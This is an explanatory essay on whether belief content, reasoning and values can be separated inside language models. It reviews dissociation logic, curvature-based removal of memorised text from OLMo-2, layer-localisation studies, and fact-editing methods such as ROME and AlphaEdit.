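# Can belief content and reasoning ability be separated inside neural networks?

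## What it would mean for knowledge, reasoning and values to be separate

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The model uses the same weights to store facts, draw conclusions from them, and determine which requests to refuse. Developers often want to change only one of these abilities. For example, if a model finished training in March, its developer would like to add the result of a November election without making the model worse at arithmetic or more likely to help with fraud.

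Can someone update a model's knowledge without changing its reasoning or values? The question comes up whenever a company updates a deployed model or tries to make one forget something dangerous. Proposals to have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more also depend on the answer. Many experiments bear on the question, but "separate" can mean several things, and a result can answer the question for one meaning while leaving it open for others.

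### One answer, taken apart

Belief content means the factual claims a model stores or treats as true, whether or not they are correct. Reasoning ability is the capacity to derive new conclusions from information, whatever its source. Values are the dispositions that determine what a model aims for, favours or refuses across situations.

Suppose someone with a bad headache asks a chatbot at 8 pm whether they can take two more 500 mg paracetamol tablets. They took two at 2 pm and another two at 6 pm. A good reply tells them to wait until 10 pm. To give that reply, the model needs to know that adults should leave at least four hours between doses, and it has to add four hours to 6 pm. It also needs a disposition to give an unwelcome answer to someone who is clearly hoping for a yes.

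Knowledge, reasoning and values can each fail alone. If the weights store "six hours" instead of four, the model will answer "midnight" even though its arithmetic is correct. It may have the right interval but miscalculate the time. Or it may get both right and still answer "go ahead", because training rewarded it for pleasing people. We can't tell from a bad reply alone which of these went wrong, since a "yes" at eight o'clock could come from any of them.

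The boundaries between knowledge, reasoning and values are also blurry. Knowing that 7 × 8 = 56 could count as a stored fact or as a small piece of reasoning. Refusing a dangerous request also depends on knowledge. A model that doesn't know a certain mixture explodes will explain how to prepare it, even if it has the same values as a model that refuses. A new belief can therefore change a model's behavior without changing its values, and counting refusals alone won't distinguish the two kinds of change. A fair test of whether an update changed a model's values has to include cases that involve only facts the update left alone.

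### How a transformer works

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a position take in information from its own vector and from those at earlier positions. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. In the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), slightly simplified, the vector at one position after $L$ layers is

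$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, $a^{(\ell)}$ is what attention adds at layer $\ell$, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is what the MLP layer adds. The residual stream is the only channel between layers. At the top, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, picks one, and runs again on the longer text.

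When a language model completes the sentence "Between doses of paracetamol, adults should wait at least", attention at the last word can bring in information from "paracetamol", and the MLP layers can add what training associated with it, which raises the score of "four". Researchers have traced much factual recall to the MLP layers. But those layers also process every token when the model does arithmetic or refuses a request, so finding facts there doesn't show that they only store facts.

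A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, and changing them takes training or a direct edit. Its activations, the numbers that appear in the vectors and inside the layers as it processes a text, change with the text.

The first stage of training produces a base model, which only predicts text. Post-training then gives the model its assistant behaviour, reasoning habits and values, mostly by adjusting weights that already hold the facts. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

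### Separate in what sense?

Two abilities are behaviourally separate if the model's performance on one can vary without its performance on the other varying. They are representationally separate if they correspond to different directions in the activations, where a direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across the numbers in a vector. They are structurally separate if they depend on different weights. Two abilities can fairly easily be separate in one of these senses but not in another.

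Suppose a toy network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and two abilities whose scores are $A = u + v$ and $B = u - v$. The abilities lie along different directions in the space of weights, but they are not structurally separate, because each depends on both weights. Yet raising $u$ and $v$ by 1 each raises $A$ by 2 and leaves $B$ unchanged. Behavioural separation does not require separate directions in the activations either. A network could encode one of two beliefs and one of two dispositions in a single number, using the values 0 to 3 for the four combinations. Later layers could decode both, and either could change without the other, even though they share a single direction.

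Separate directions do not require separate weights. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the regions of activation space that language and arithmetic occupy, with controls such as equations spelled out in words, and reports a dissociation with some unintuitive properties. The same weights can produce both regions, so the finding does not show whether the weights are separate. Separation in the activations can still be useful. In the experiments in *When Less Language is More* (2025), removing language-specific components from the activations in a model's middle layers and restoring them in higher layers improved reasoning across many languages without changing the weights.

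Separate directions also don't guarantee that two things can vary independently in a network's behaviour. A network could have one direction for "this dose is dangerous" and another for "warn the user", with a later layer that always computes the warning from the danger. Researchers would find two directions, but no prompt would change one without changing the other.

Knowledge and reasoning can also be located in different parts of a network without being separable. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, 2025) divides a model's answering into a knowledge retrieval phase and a reasoning adjustment phase, and concludes that knowledge resides mainly in the lower layers while reasoning operates in the higher ones. Even if this is right, the higher layers get their input from the residual stream, which the lower layers write to, so deleting the lower layers would break the reasoning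 too. Different weights can also write to the same direction in the residual stream, where their contributions mix.

The developer with an election result to add ultimately cares about the model's behaviour. But structural separation would make the update easier to make and check, because the developer could change some weights, leave the others alone, and know in advance where to look for damage.

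### Single and double dissociation

The classic evidence for separation comes from seeing which abilities survive damage. If an intervention harms one ability and spares another, the result is called a dissociation. If a second intervention does the reverse, the dissociation is double. Neuropsychologists developed this reasoning by studying patients with brain lesions. In the standard example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* also uses, lesions in Broca's area impair the production of speech, while lesions in Wernicke's area impair its comprehension.

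A single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task but spares another, may show only that the impaired task is more fragile. Suppose that naming capital cities and multiplying three-digit numbers use exactly the same pool of weights, but naming capitals requires 30% of the pool to survive and multiplication requires 70%. Destroying half the pool would ruin multiplication and spare the naming of capitals, which would look like a separation even though both tasks use the same weights.

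A double dissociation rules out a single shared resource $r$, provided that neither score ever falls when $r$ rises. Suppose the first lesion leaves $r_1$ of the resource and the second leaves $r_2$. If the multiplication score is higher after the second lesion than after the first, then $r_2 > r_1$, so the score for naming capitals cannot be lower after the second lesion. If it is lower, a single shared resource cannot explain the data. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a formal version of this argument for measures in experimental psychology.

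A double dissociation rules out a single common resource but not shared parts, so it shows less than people tend to assume. In the toy network, lowering both weights by 1 cuts $A$ by 2 and leaves $B$ unchanged, while lowering $u$ by 1 and raising $v$ by 1 cuts $B$ by 2 and leaves $A$ unchanged. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though every weight serves both abilities. *Systemic neuropsychology* makes the corresponding point about brains, citing a long literature in which double dissociations emerge from distributed networks without separable modules.

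Large language models do show dissociations in both directions. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron (internal unit) in the MLP layers contributed by multiplying the change in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with the values from the alternative problem, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

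| Neurons disrupted | Accuracy lost on tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models with disrupted language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before. Those with disrupted physical-reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This is strong evidence that trained networks can develop specialised parts without anyone designing them.

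However, the study does not show that knowledge, reasoning and values are separate. It does not cover values, or stored facts as a category. One of its physical-reasoning items requires working out whether a calm lake or ploughed earth reflects sunlight, which takes a fact about water as much as an inference, so its domains mix belief content with reasoning ability. The method could also entirely miss general machinery that all the domains share, because a neuron that does the same work for 86 + 15 and for 86 + 16 shows no change between them and gets no credit.

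Han and colleagues looked for separation in models that other people had trained for ordinary purposes. Developers can also build separation in, either by putting facts in their own component or by using a training method that pushes different abilities into different weights. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), a study of grammatical form versus the use of language to reason and draw on knowledge, notes that today's models have no such division built in and that new architectures or training procedures might be necessary to get one. A model built with a detachable fact store shows that separation is possible, but it does not help someone who has to update a model without one. Failure to find separation in ordinary models also does not show that nobody could build it.

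### Probes, ablation and fine-tuning

A linear probe tests for representational separation. The researcher collects activation vectors $h$ from, say, a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the true ones. If the score also sorts new sentences correctly, information about truth is present along $w$, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and urges care about what to conclude from its presence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason for care, since it reports that probes, and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with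 random weights. An untrained network has no beliefs to find, so researchers should report a probing result alongside the same test on an untrained network.

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network and measuring what the network can no longer do. The part may be a set of weights, a neuron or an attention head (one of the units that make up the attention part of a layer). In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers ablated attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, and its telling of Cinderella became fragmented and incoherent. They also tried steering, which adds a direction to the activations without removing anything. A steered Qwen3.5-9B told a fluent story that had little to do with Cinderella. Unlike a probe, both methods show that something in the network affects behaviour, but both can also disrupt more than they target. After an ablation,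 the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training, so an ability may fail even if the removed part never served it.

Fine-tuning comes closest to what a developer would do. Researchers test a model's beliefs, reasoning and values before and after training it on new material. The result shows which of these change together with that particular training method and data, but little about where any of them is stored in the network. The data also usually contain more than the intended lesson. News articles, for example, have a tone and a point of view as well as facts.

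A complete account of the mechanism would be better than any of these, but no one has one for a large model. Such an account was long the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on 3 December that the team had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, partly because of the need to catch and explain misbehaviour in present-day models. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Even very small networks are hard to understand fully. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reported that researchers at the Alignment Research Center had studied a set of tiny networks, that the largest one they more or less fully understood had 32 weights, and that serious effort on one with 432 had failed. Most of the evidence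 on separation therefore comes from interventions, in which researchers change something and then measure everything else.

Some researchers are more optimistic about reading networks directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that most neurons in modern models are legible, and estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of them (strictly, of neuron "poles") have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise describe neurons as sparse and predictable units of computation. If they are right, separate parts would be much easier to look for, but a neuron with one clear job could still serve more than one ability. For example, a neuron that responds to the name of a drug might supply the safe dose in one answer and help trigger a refusal in another.

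## Removing memorised material from OLMo-2 and testing what remains

Language models can recite parts of their training text word for word. Recitation is an unusually clear case of stored content, because repeating a passage takes no inference. Deleting what a model recites while leaving its reasoning intact would be evidence that the two depend on at least partly different weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), using OLMo-2 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights.

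OLMo-2's training data are public, so the researchers could search them for text the model had memorised. They took stretches of 112 tokens, gave the model the first 64, and counted a passage as memorised if the model predicted all of the other 48 correctly. They used half of the resulting 1,000 passages to tune their method and the other half to test it. They also tested it on 512 historical quotations that the model could finish exactly, none of which they used for tuning.

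### Why memorised passages lie in flat directions

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next token. Once training has settled, a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in some direction $d$ through the space of weights changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, d^\top H d$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of the loss's second derivatives. The quantity $d^\top H d$ is the curvature along $d$. If it is high, a small change to the weights damages the model's predictions badly. If it is close to zero, the direction is flat and the change hardly matters.

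Merullo and colleagues looked for memorised material in the low-curvature directions, because they averaged the curvature over many texts. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, which might suggest looking in the high-curvature directions instead. For example, a model that relies on very exact weight settings to recite a licence notice will make mistakes as soon as those settings shift.

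Suppose there are 10,000 texts, and one direction is used only to recite one of them. Its curvature is 100 for that text and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.01. Another direction helps with grammar in every text and has a curvature of 1 for each, so its average is 1. The reciting direction is therefore a hundred times flatter than the grammar direction on average, even though it is a hundred times sharper on the text it recites. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) give the general argument in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*: curvature adds up across examples when many of them share a direction, while the average curvature of a direction that serves one example is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the dataset.

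### Sorting a weight matrix by curvature

The full Hessian is far too large to compute. A weight matrix with 11,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 44 million weights, and a table with one entry for every pair of them would have about two quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an older technique that replaces this table with two small ones. If $a$ is the vector of activations entering a weight matrix $W$, and $g$ is the gradient at its output (how the loss responds to each output number), then

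$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \qquad F \approx G \otimes A$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights and is used in place of the Hessian. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of $G$ multiplies every entry of $A$. For the matrix above, $A$ and $G$ together have 137 million entries. The researchers estimated both from about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text, without using any information about which passages the model had memorised.

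They then split $A$ and $G$ into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ is a pattern in the incoming activations, and its eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly that pattern appears across the texts. Each eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ is a pattern in the output, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how much the loss depends on it. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $U_A$ and $U_G$, the weight matrix becomes

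$$C = U_G^\top W U_A, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

The number $C_{ij}$ is the strength with which the matrix turns input pattern $j$ into output pattern $i$. This step loses nothing, since $U_G C U_A^\top$ gives back $W$. The researchers assigned each pair of patterns a curvature mass,

$$\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j$$

They kept just enough of the highest-mass pairs to make up a chosen share of the total mass, set every other $C_{ij}$ to zero, and converted the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

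Suppose the $\lambda$ values are 9 and 1 and the $\mu$ values are 3 and 1. The four masses are then 27, 9, 3 and 1, which add up to 40. If the edit has to keep 60% of the mass, the largest pair is enough, because it holds 67.5% of the total. The edit deletes the other three connections, however strong they are, so keeping 60% of the curvature mass can mean deleting most of a matrix.

The final version kept 60% of the mass in MLP layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32. It changed two of the three weight matrices in each of those layers, the gate and up projections. The researchers chose these settings by trying many combinations of layers and shares and checking how well each suppressed passages they knew the model had memorised. They needed these passages to decide where to cut, but not to calculate the curvature.

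### What the edited model could still do

Before the edit, OLMo-2 7B completed 99.9% of the test passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4% of the training passages and 16.1% of the historical quotations exactly. With BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses a list of unwanted passages to learn which individual weights to switch off, the model still completed 6.0% of the training passages and 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature edit was much better at suppressing kinds of text that had not been singled out for removal.

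Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited model on other tasks, including closed-book questions, which it had to answer from its weights, and open-book questions, which came with a text to consult.

| Type of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy maths | 66–74% |
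| Recitation | 3–16% |

The most informative comparison uses TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with and without the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. The edit lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% without the page, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with it. The edited model could evidently still understand most of the questions and find answers in a text, including some answers it could no longer recall.

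The edit also did some general damage. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, rose 20% on ordinary text, from 19.04 to 22.84. Some memorised material also remained. When the researchers repeated the recitation test with the prompts shifted in position, the average length of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have fully removed any memory.

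The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Common facts were preserved about as well as logic, probably because the weights that supply them are useful for many texts and so have a higher average curvature. The edit therefore did not remove belief content as a category.

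### Does a wrong sum count as a failure of reasoning?

The result for maths is harder to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, and the task is to find the total. The original model worked out 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, wrote 20 + 80 + 160, and answered 260. The edited model wrote the same steps and the same sum but answered 220.

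Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, links it to Andrej Karpathy's idea of a "cognitive core" with much of its knowledge removed. It takes this answer as a sign that reasoning survived and calculation failed. That is a fair description, but this is a single example and other answers changed more. Results on other tests fit the same description. In MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice exams, the maths score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while computer science stayed at about 26%. Scores for counting the objects in a list fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, while scores for evaluating expressions such as "not True and False" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

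But if reasoning ability is the capacity to derive new conclusions from information, then adding three numbers on the page is a kind of reasoning, and the edit damaged it more than it damaged closed-book recall. Claiming that the edit removed memory and left reasoning alone requires counting arithmetic as a kind of memory. People know their times tables by heart, and a model of this size may have memorised many sums. Merullo and colleagues consider that explanation, but they also suggest that the model may calculate the answers, using precise machinery that few other tasks need.

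Later work on a different model supports the view that models calculate sums rather than recall them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers in a circular form. The model also uses it to work out which month comes six months after August. Nobody has shown that OLMo-2 contains the same module. If it does, the edit could have damaged the module even though the module doesn't store memorised sums.

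That could happen because average curvature measures how much a component matters across the sampled text, and even a completely general skill may rarely be needed. For example, a model might use a mechanism that can add any two numbers on only one token in a thousand. If the mechanism's curvature is 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.001. The direction used to recite a single text in the earlier example had an average of 0.01, so an edit that removes flat directions would delete the adding mechanism first.

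Bernstein and colleagues derive a related problem in a simple linear model. Its inputs contain $r$ informative features and $d$ "barcode" features, which are random numbers that help it memorise individual examples and nothing else. Each barcode feature has a variance of 1. With $n$ training examples, an informative feature blends into the barcode directions if its variance is below

$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

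With $d = 100$ and $n - r = 400$, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.2 is below this threshold, so it would be mixed with the noise, and deleting the weakest directions would delete part of it. Something similar may happen to rare facts and precise arithmetic in OLMo-2.

### How strong is the dissociation?

Taken alone, the curvature edit gives a single dissociation, which could mean only that recall and arithmetic are more fragile than logic. On some of the logic tasks, the unedited model was also already close to chance. It scored 15.2% on a puzzle about tracking seven shuffled objects, where guessing would give about 14%, so the edited model's 16.8% is no evidence that an ability survived. Better evidence comes from tasks on which the original model clearly beat guessing, such as evaluating Boolean expressions and working out from a chain of statements who is telling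 the truth. On the second of these, the score went from 82.4% to 82.8% after the edit, against 50% for guessing.

BalancedSubnet partly tests the fragility explanation, because it changed the same model and raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, to 23.59. It left TriviaQA at 76.6%, compared with 64.8% after the curvature edit. But it cut accuracy at sorting words alphabetically from 13.6% to 0.4%, while the curvature edit left that score unchanged. A single shared resource cannot explain this double dissociation.

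I would not put much weight on this, though.

The model edited with BalancedSubnet sometimes repeated the word "measure" over and over, so its failure at sorting words may reflect broken output. The model also did very badly on a separate test of factual relations, which does not fit the idea that BalancedSubnet spares facts.

Flat directions are also linked to memorisation in other kinds of network. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the labels were random, which it could learn only by memorising them. Their edit reduced how often the classifier gave the memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and it then gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images. Bernstein and colleagues, working independently with small networks, calculated the Fisher information of each layer exactly. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to a classifier's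 training data. When they kept only the 45 highest-curvature directions in the first layer, accuracy on real images stayed close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%.

The same procedure separated nothing in the last layer. In the experiment that used wrong labels instead of noise images, the separation in one late layer also weakened when Bernstein and colleagues included the mislabelled images in the curvature calculation. The weights that appear to store memorised material therefore depend on the layer and on the data used to measure curvature. They warn that the pattern may change in larger models, and that memorised content may behave differently when it is semantic or spread over many examples, which is true of most facts in a language model.

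The evidence on language models comes from one family, OLMo-2. Merullo and colleagues also suppressed recitation in a smaller OLMo-2 with one billion weights, but reported the full range of tasks only for the larger model. They did not test values. With their method, researchers also have to find stored content among weights trained for everything at once, whereas a design such as Engram has a separate memory table that they can switch off.

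### Knowledge in lower layers, reasoning in higher ones?

Editing layers 23 to 25, which are in the upper part of OLMo-2, harmed factual recall much more than logic. One would expect the opposite if knowledge sat in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones, as Yang proposed in July 2025. The two findings can be reconciled if the upper layers help to express facts that the lower layers have retrieved.

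Yang put multiple-choice questions to 15 models in two ways. A "fast" prompt asked for the answer alone, and a "slow" prompt asked for a long chain of thought first. Yang treated accuracy on the fast prompt as a measure of knowledge, and the gain from slow thinking as a measure of reasoning:

$$\delta = A_{\text{slow}} - A_{\text{fast}}$$

On average, slow thinking raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics and lowered it by 3.0 points in political science. These figures are useful for deciding when to ask for a chain of thought, but $\delta$ is a poor measure of reasoning ability. A model may draw an inference without writing any steps, and $\delta$ would count that as knowledge. $\delta$ also subtracts new mistakes from corrections. Qwen 1.5B corrected its answer on 13.8% of the questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 17.7%, so its reasoning score is −3.9.

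The claim about layers rests on how similar each layer's activations were under the two prompts, which Yang measured in Qwen 7B and LLaMA 8B using a score called centred kernel alignment. The lower layers stayed similar and the higher ones diverged, and Yang attributed the divergence to reasoning. But the fast prompt required a single letter, while the slow prompt required sections headed "Thought" and "Solution". The higher layers prepare the next token, so they would probably diverge even without a difference in reasoning. A prompt for an answer in French and one for the same answer in English might produce the same pattern.

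*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a more direct test, deleting one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, deleting an early layer from LLaMA lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, while deleting later ones had almost no effect. On GSM8K, deleting certain middle or deep layers lowered accuracy sharply, in some cases by more than 50 points in Qwen.

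Song and colleagues scored the two tests differently, so this result may not support Yang as much as it seems to. For HellaSwag they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, and for GSM8K they had it write out an answer. When they scored a single benchmark both ways, only the earliest layers looked important under the probability comparison, while written answers also depended on the middle and deep layers. The scoring method could therefore explain much of the apparent difference between knowledge and reasoning. In another GSM8K experiment, with LLaMA-3.1-8B and a version of it trained on a stronger model's output, the shallow and middle layers mattered most.

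In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat knowledge and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, since most tasks need some of both. They sorted 24 benchmarks by what most of the questions in each require, then ran the questions through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of their measures was the share of numbers in each layer's output that were close to zero. In the lower layers, this share varied between benchmarks but did not differ significantly between the knowledge and reasoning groups. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every question shrank the variation between benchmarks and largely changed their order. Comparing two prompts as different as Yang's is therefore risky, since one added word can change this measure so much.

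Wang and colleagues did find a difference with linear probes, which they trained to read the correct option from the activations before the model had written anything. They used three models and four benchmarks. On the two factual benchmarks, the probes became more accurate through the middle and late layers. On the two logic and maths benchmarks, their accuracy stayed close to the baseline in two of the models and improved somewhat in the third. The difference remained when they swapped the prompt templates. A plausible explanation is that a model can often retrieve a fact before it starts to answer, but has to work out a maths problem as it writes.

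Even so, the factual answers became readable in the middle and late layers, which does not support the idea that knowledge belongs to the lower layers. The study covers only English benchmarks, and its probes cover only multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues did not remove or overwrite anything inside the models, so their results are associations and cannot show which layers a task needs. For now, a developer who wants to change a model's facts without harming its reasoning cannot choose which weights to edit by layer depth alone.

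## Editing a single fact and checking whether inferences follow

The curvature edit removed memorised text from OLMo-2 in bulk. Knowledge editing changes what a model treats as true about one chosen matter, without retraining the model from scratch. It also tests separation more directly. In a program that stores facts in a database and draws conclusions with separate code, changing one entry changes every conclusion that depends on it. If a language model worked this way, an edit to one fact would carry through to its consequences without further edits.

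### How ROME rewrites one fact

Many editing methods, known as locate-then-edit methods, find the part of the network that recalls a fact and then change the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early example, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). One of the paper's illustrations edits a model so that it places the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris.

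To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the tower's name, which usually makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring one saved activation at a time. If restoring an activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation carries information the answer depends on. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows one trace of GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, in which the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

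Across 1,000 facts in the smaller GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLP layers contributed much more to this recovery than attention did, so Meng and colleagues chose to edit an MLP layer.

An MLP layer in these models has two weight matrices. The first produces a vector of neuron activations $k$, and the second, $W$, turns it into the layer's output $v = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a key-value store, in which $k$ identifies the Space Needle and $v$ carries information about it. The edit then takes three steps:

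1. Run the model on the tower's name after 50 short random openings, and average the activations at the last token of the name. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. With all weights fixed, search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The search penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

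The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ measures which directions are common among the keys in ordinary Wikipedia text, and $C^{-1}$ makes the change smaller along those directions. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

The edit can still change the outputs for other keys. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, the Space Needle's key is $(1, 0)$, and the key for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The two keys have a dot product of 0.6, so the market's output shifts by 60% of the change made for the Space Needle, which may push it towards Paris as well.

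In tests on GPT-J, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% with rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, the right answer was still more probable than the new one in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. These measures are generous because they only check which of two answers, such as "Paris" and "Seattle", is more probable, even if the model would write neither.

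The edits also had some effect beyond the edited sentence. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text stating that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. That fits the new field, but nothing in the edit implied it. Edits worked in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle did not change its output about Seattle's famous landmarks.

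### Protecting other facts during thousands of edits

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. MEMIT solves for weights that map the edited keys to their new values while keeping the old values for a large sample of other keys. These two aims can conflict, and the resulting damage builds up over successive edits.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a projection. They took keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computed a matrix $P$ that removes, from any proposed change, the part that would affect those keys. They then solved

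$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_p$ holds the keys from earlier edits. The first term makes the new facts take hold, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits.

In the example with two keys, the projection removes the part of $(1, 0)$ that lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$, which leaves $(0.64, -0.48)$. This vector has a dot product of 0 with the market's key and 0.64 with the tower's key. Dividing by 0.64 gives an update that changes the tower's output by the full amount and leaves the market's output unchanged. Real keys have some component in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat very weakly used directions as free, which makes the protection approximate.

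They compared the methods after 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 8B, using invented facts:

| Method | New answer preferred | Same, with rephrased prompts | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8% | 11% | 89% |
| ROME | 64% | 61% | 49% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 65% | 52% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 94% | 68% |

AlphaEdit is clearly better here, although performance on similar subjects still falls well below its level before editing. MEMIT inserted new answers about as well on the older GPT-J as AlphaEdit does on LLaMA3, so the size of AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model.

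The projection could also make inference worse, because it protects every fact in the sample, including any that should change with the edit. If the sample contains a statement that Seattle's best-known landmark is the Space Needle, the projection will help preserve that statement even after an edit moves the tower to Paris. The scores in the table don't measure this problem, because they cover only the edited fact, rewordings of it and facts about other subjects.

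### What else should change?

If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is in France, visitors pay in euros, and local time is usually nine hours ahead of Seattle's. Its observation deck has no view of Mount Rainier. A list of landmarks in Paris should include it. Its height should stay the same, and so should the location of Pike Place Market. The edit leaves other matters open. For example, the tower opened for the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle, and a model could reconcile this with the edit by moving the fair to Paris or having someone ship the tower across the Atlantic.

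*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the changes to related facts that an edit implies. It tested prominent editing methods on the RippleEdits benchmark and found that they often failed to make these changes consistently. The benchmark covers only single edits and consequences up to two steps away, so it omits most of what an edit might imply.

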